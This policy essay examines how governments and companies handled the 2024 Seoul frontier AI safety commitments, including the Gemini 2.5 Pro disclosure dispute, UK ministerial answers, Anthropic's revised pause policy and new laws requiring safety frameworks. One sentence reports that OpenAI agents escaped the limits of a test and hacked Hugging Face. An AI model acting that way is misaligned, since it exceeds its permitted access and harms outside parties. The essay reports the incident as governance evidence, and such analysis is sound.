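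The American objections were different. Caroli reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final text omits existential risk but includes the other two, so if the report is right, France accepted only part of the demand.

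American pressure may therefore help to explain why the statement doesn't mention catastrophic risk, though Bouverot was already sceptical of the subject. Even if the statement had kept the promise of monitoring, the United States, home to eleven of the twenty signatories of the commitments, would not have signed it.

### What researchers had asked of Paris

In January 2025, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. They hoped the summit would secure the future of the summit series, bring in senior figures from the United States and China, and show progress on past promises.

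The Paris summit met the first two aims, at least nominally. India agreed to host the next summit, Vance attended and China signed the statement. On the third aim, Dennis and colleagues made three requests about the Seoul commitments. They wanted more signatories, particularly from China, and two Chinese companies joined just before the summit. They also wanted companies to update attendees on their frameworks, but apart from Hooker's remarks, this happened only offsite. Finally, they wanted the summits to become the main international forum for tracking the commitments, an idea the drafters had considered in some form and then dropped.

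These requests were modest and did not require France to win new concessions from companies. A public list of which companies had published would have been a start. Dennis and colleagues accepted that, with a new administration in Washington, locking in earlier commitments might matter more than strengthening them. Markus Anderljung, a co-author, warned before the summit that "commitments without follow-ups might just be empty words".

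### The critics and the French answers

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, told Transformer that the leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Before the summit, he had said that France seemed to be signalling that it would not put obligations on companies wanting to do business there. Bengio wrote that, given the science, leaders needed to take major risks much more seriously and that the summit had "missed this opportunity", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

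Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also called Paris a "missed opportunity", though he thanked the French government for bringing people together. He came closest to addressing follow-up. He was pleased that companies had committed to safety plans, but said that governments "need to enforce the transparency of these plans" and should help outside evaluators measure the risks. It was striking for a signatory to ask governments to be stricter than the hosts had been, although Anthropic already had a detailed framework, so enforcement would have burdened it less than companies without one.

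The French gave most of their answers before the summit. Bouverot said that nobody could solve everything and that France wanted to work "from the level of scientific consensus". She had some reason to be cautious, because experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to escape human control. But the International AI Safety Report, which France and some 30 other countries had backed, was the main attempt to establish what scientists did agree on. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room at the summit.

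Doubts about runaway AI were not a reason to ignore the frameworks, because many of them also deal with cyberattacks and biological weapons. French officials had promised in the press kit to work on the "serious risks" of malicious use. France took one step in this direction on 3 February by announcing INESIA, its own institute for evaluating AI. Wildeford welcomed it but pointed out that it was mainly a joint programme of existing bodies, without new resources.

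### Mistral

As Mistral's home government, France had more standing with the company than any other government, but Mistral published no framework. Wildeford pointed this out within days and added that "it seems like no one cares".

No French official is known to have commented publicly on the missing framework during the summit or in the days after it. Officials may have raised it privately, as the commitments allow, but in public they only praised Mistral. Macron welcomed an agreement between Mistral and the carmakers Peugeot and Citroën in his speech on deadline day, and the press kit lists Mistral among the world's top AI champions.

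France had reasons not to press Mistral about its lack of a framework. It had tried to soften the EU's AI Act partly out of concern for the company, as Neuillé describes, and Mistral co-founder Cédric O was a former French digital minister. However, France does not seem to have publicly questioned any of the other companies without a framework either, so its silence does not show special treatment for Mistral.

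Mistral might have argued that its models were not advanced enough to count as frontier AI under the Seoul text. The French government would have found this awkward to accept, because its press kit lists Mistral Large among "some of the world's most powerful foundation models".

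## How governments responded after the deadline

Six weeks after the Paris summit, Google released one of the world's most capable models without publishing anything about its safety tests. Google already had a safety framework, so critics asked whether it was keeping its other Seoul commitments. The dispute is the clearest recorded example of how a host government handled an alleged breach.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

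Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, and within days offered it to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests but would not publish a model card until the full launch. Fortune (2025) then asked whether AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model, and Google did not answer.

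The safety documents came out in stages, which TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, both describe:

- On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card with a brief section on safety tests.
- On 28 April it added a 17-page document, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It mentioned outside testers without naming them.
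- In late June it published a longer technical report.

The campaign group PauseAI argued that Google had broken the spirit of Commitment I and the letter of Commitment VIII. According to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, none of these documents named the outside testers or stated whether any government had taken part.

The charge that Google broke Commitment I is fairly weak. Companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had done so, and a late model card doesn't show that the tests were late. Commitment VII requires companies to be open with the public about how they carry out these assessments, but it sets no deadline.

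PauseAI had a stronger case under Commitment VIII, which commits companies to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks. One sentence about AISI would have been enough, but Google did not provide it even when a reporter asked. Google could argue that VIII also has no deadline and does not require a separate explanation for each model, but the commitment would mean very little if a company could delay its explanation indefinitely.

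On 29 August PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The press reported 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish a timetable for its future safety reports. They also asked it to name the government agencies and outside testers involved in each release, and to give the dates of their tests.

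Google replied through the press that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul ones. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI and with outside groups including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But AISI received the model only after its release, so its findings could not have influenced Google's decision to launch. Google answered the question about government testing five months late, and only for this model. Neither TIME nor Nolan reported that Google had agreed to any of the letter's three requests.

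Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London. The letter is therefore not evidence that Google behaved worse than its rivals.

### The British government's answers

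By the time the letter appeared, DSIT had answered three parliamentary questions on the subject. The first was whether the technology secretary would discuss Google's compliance with the company. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on 2 July 2025 that "we expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Clark welcomed Google's latest framework and said AISI was in continuing discussions with all major developers, including Google DeepMind, about putting their frameworks into practice.

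The second question was what assessment the technology secretary had made of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 7 July Clark gave the same answer, word for word, according to Parallel Parliament. Clark praised a publication but gave no assessment of Google's compliance and did not mention the model.

The third question, answered the same day, was about what DSIT was doing to help ensure that all signatories honoured their commitments. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Clark again cites the expectation and the discussions but mentions no further steps.

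DSIT was well placed to say more. AISI was part of the department, so officials could have found out whether and when Google had provided the model. They could have published that date without judging Google, unless they had agreed to keep it confidential.

In a Commons debate in December 2025, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said she did not "completely agree with the Government that AI companies are conforming with international agreements". She also asked for a bill that would make testing of frontier models compulsory before release, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. A year later, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) noted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the party had yet to introduce them.

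Ministers continued to distance themselves from the frameworks. In February 2026 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, described them as "developers' own risk management policies", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were insufficient. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, began his reply with existing rules on how people use AI and new powers over chatbots, as Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026) records. Neither the rules nor the powers address whether a developer has followed its framework.

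Pressure increased that July after several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether the government believed voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident" or was considering new legal requirements. In the same letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how confident he was in developers' testing before release. She requested a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it, but no reply appears to be public.

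The government came closest to answering on 23 September, when Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs a different committee, the business committee, that it was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Narayan left open the possibility of legislation but did not say whether the existing promises were enough.

Byrne's committee was much more definite in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of risk thresholds, independent checks on companies' safety claims and powers to halt a release. The Seoul commitments let companies decide which risks society should accept, but the committee concluded that government, accountable to Parliament, must make those decisions.

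On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue through its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists his four guardrails: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks, and AI should serve the public good. AISI will publish details of possible international standards for discussion.

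The independent checks would fill the largest gap in the Seoul commitments. But Burnham has not yet said who would carry them out, what they could inspect or what would happen to a company that failed them. The announcement does not mention the Seoul commitments, so it is unclear whether the compact would build on them or start again. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a British AI bill.

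### The Delhi summit and Anthropic's promise to pause

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, a year after the companies' deadline. In the December debate, an MP had warned ministers that the summits seemed to be putting economic benefits first. Companies made new voluntary promises in Delhi, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages and cultural settings. These did not replace the Seoul commitments, but the Indian hosts are not known to have reviewed the earlier commitments or asked the remaining signatories for their frameworks.

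Later that month Anthropic changed one of the best-known promises in any framework. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards were too weak for the model's capabilities. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to do this regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if it stopped alone while less careful companies continued. It kept a narrower promise to delay development in some circumstances where it had a significant lead.

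That is a serious argument, but Commitment IV, the promise to stop if mitigations cannot keep a risk below its threshold, has no exception for competition. If Anthropic exceeded a threshold and continued because its rivals were doing so, it would break that promise, even if its own policy allowed this.

The change does not show that Anthropic has done this, but its framework no longer fully reflects Commitment IV, which is a problem with publication. Anthropic could respond that the opening of the Seoul text lets companies' approaches "evolve" if they explain why, as Anthropic did. This plausibly covers moving a threshold. It less plausibly covers dropping the consequence of crossing one, because Commitment IV would then bind a company only for as long as the company wished.

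No government that hosted a summit is known to have commented on the change. Even a short statement that Commitment IV still applied would have shown other signatories how the hosts understood it.

### Laws and codes that now require frameworks

The European Union, California and South Korea now require some of the companies to do part of what they promised voluntarily in Seoul. The rules differ in which companies they cover and how much they require.

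| Rules | Developers covered | Who receives the framework | Who can penalise a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office; the public may see only a summary | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The public, on the developer's website | California's attorney general, through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
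| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of models above a computing threshold, also 10²⁶ operations | The science ministry receives the results of risk management, but the law requires no public framework | The science ministry, with fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if a developer ignores an order to correct a breach |

The EU code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while those that refuse, as Meta did, must show this another way. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaching the Act. Mistral signed the code, so if it has a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office the sort of document it never published for the Paris deadline.

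SB 53 comes closest to making the Seoul commitments law. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, and the attorney general can act if a developer breaks either requirement. But the companies still set their own thresholds, and the revenue requirement probably excludes Inflection AI, the only American company among the original sixteen that had published nothing.

The Californian law would also have settled much of the Gemini dispute. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must have published a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so Google might again call a release "experimental", but it would struggle to make that case for a model it had offered to hundreds of millions of people.

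South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026 and is much weaker. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, and the maximum fine is trivial for a company the size of Samsung. Still, the law gives the science ministry a right to information that the Seoul commitments did not. Of the three host governments, only Britain's has no comparable law, either its own or the EU's.

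### How an outside review would work

A regulator that receives a framework still has to find out whether the company follows it. Homewood and colleagues propose that companies commission third-party compliance reviews. A reviewer might, for example, examine a company whose framework promises to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks, and to get a safety committee's approval before release.

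1. The company appoints a reviewer. A large accounting firm knows how to audit, while a group such as METR understands the tests, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two in more ambitious reviews.
2. The company and the reviewer agree on access. This could cover only policies and organisation charts, or extend to staff interviews, internal reports, code and monitoring systems.
3. The reviewer turns the framework into a list of controls. Here, the company must have run the cyber test, compared the result with its threshold and obtained the committee's approval, all before release.
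4. The reviewer checks each control against evidence, such as dated test results and the committee's minutes.
5. The reviewer reports to the company's management and board. The company may then publish a summary, or share one privately with governments.
6. The company corrects any failures. In stricter versions, it delays certain releases until it complies in the most important areas, and repeats the review every year.

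In the most modest version of the review that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place and need not delay anything. Outsiders would learn almost nothing about whether the company had kept its promises. Even a thorough review would examine only the company's own framework, so the reviewer would also have to check the company against the Seoul text to settle a dispute like the one over Gemini.

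There is a good case for these reviews. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and note that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. Reviews could also ease the competitive pressure that Anthropic described by giving each company better evidence that its rivals were taking precautions.

Confidentiality is a serious objection to outside review, because a reviewer might learn about security weaknesses, release schedules or how a company trains its models. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in supervised rooms. Banks and cloud providers already allow outside security reviews, so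 the risk does not seem prohibitive.

Cost is a bigger problem for small companies. Reviewers charge fees, and managers, engineers and lawyers have to spend time helping them. Some of these costs don't depend on the review's scope, so they would be a greater burden for Magic than for Google. A narrower review would be cheaper but would also find less.

Companies might also refuse to sign a pledge that required reviews, and the Seoul hosts might have attracted fewer signatories with stricter terms. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code shows that this can happen. But some companies' attitudes have changed since 2024. In July 2026 Hassabis called for an American watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

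A less demanding option would be to ask each company to publish an account of what it had done. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recommend that companies do this six months after making a pledge. They examined promises that sixteen companies had made to the American government from 2023 onwards, which also had no monitoring, and found public evidence for an average of 54% of the points they checked. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed. A required report would have helped to show whether a company had failed to act or only failed to disclose what it did, although readers would still have to trust the company's account.

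### Quiet talks and public verdicts

The best defence of the British government's approach is that AISI can do more for the public by privately finding dangerous flaws for companies to fix than by ruling on late model cards. Baroness Lloyd said that AISI's tests had found many vulnerabilities that developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had fixed before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and depends on companies' goodwill. If ministers publicly accused Google of breaking its promises, Google might give AISI less access to its next model.

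This is a good reason for ministers to be careful about what they say, but it fits the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly. Google said AISI received that model only after the public did, so the private relationship had not secured early access. The business committee also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The argument is even weaker for signatories such as Inflection AI and 01.AI, which have published no framework and are not known to give AISI early access. Britain could have named them publicly with little to lose.
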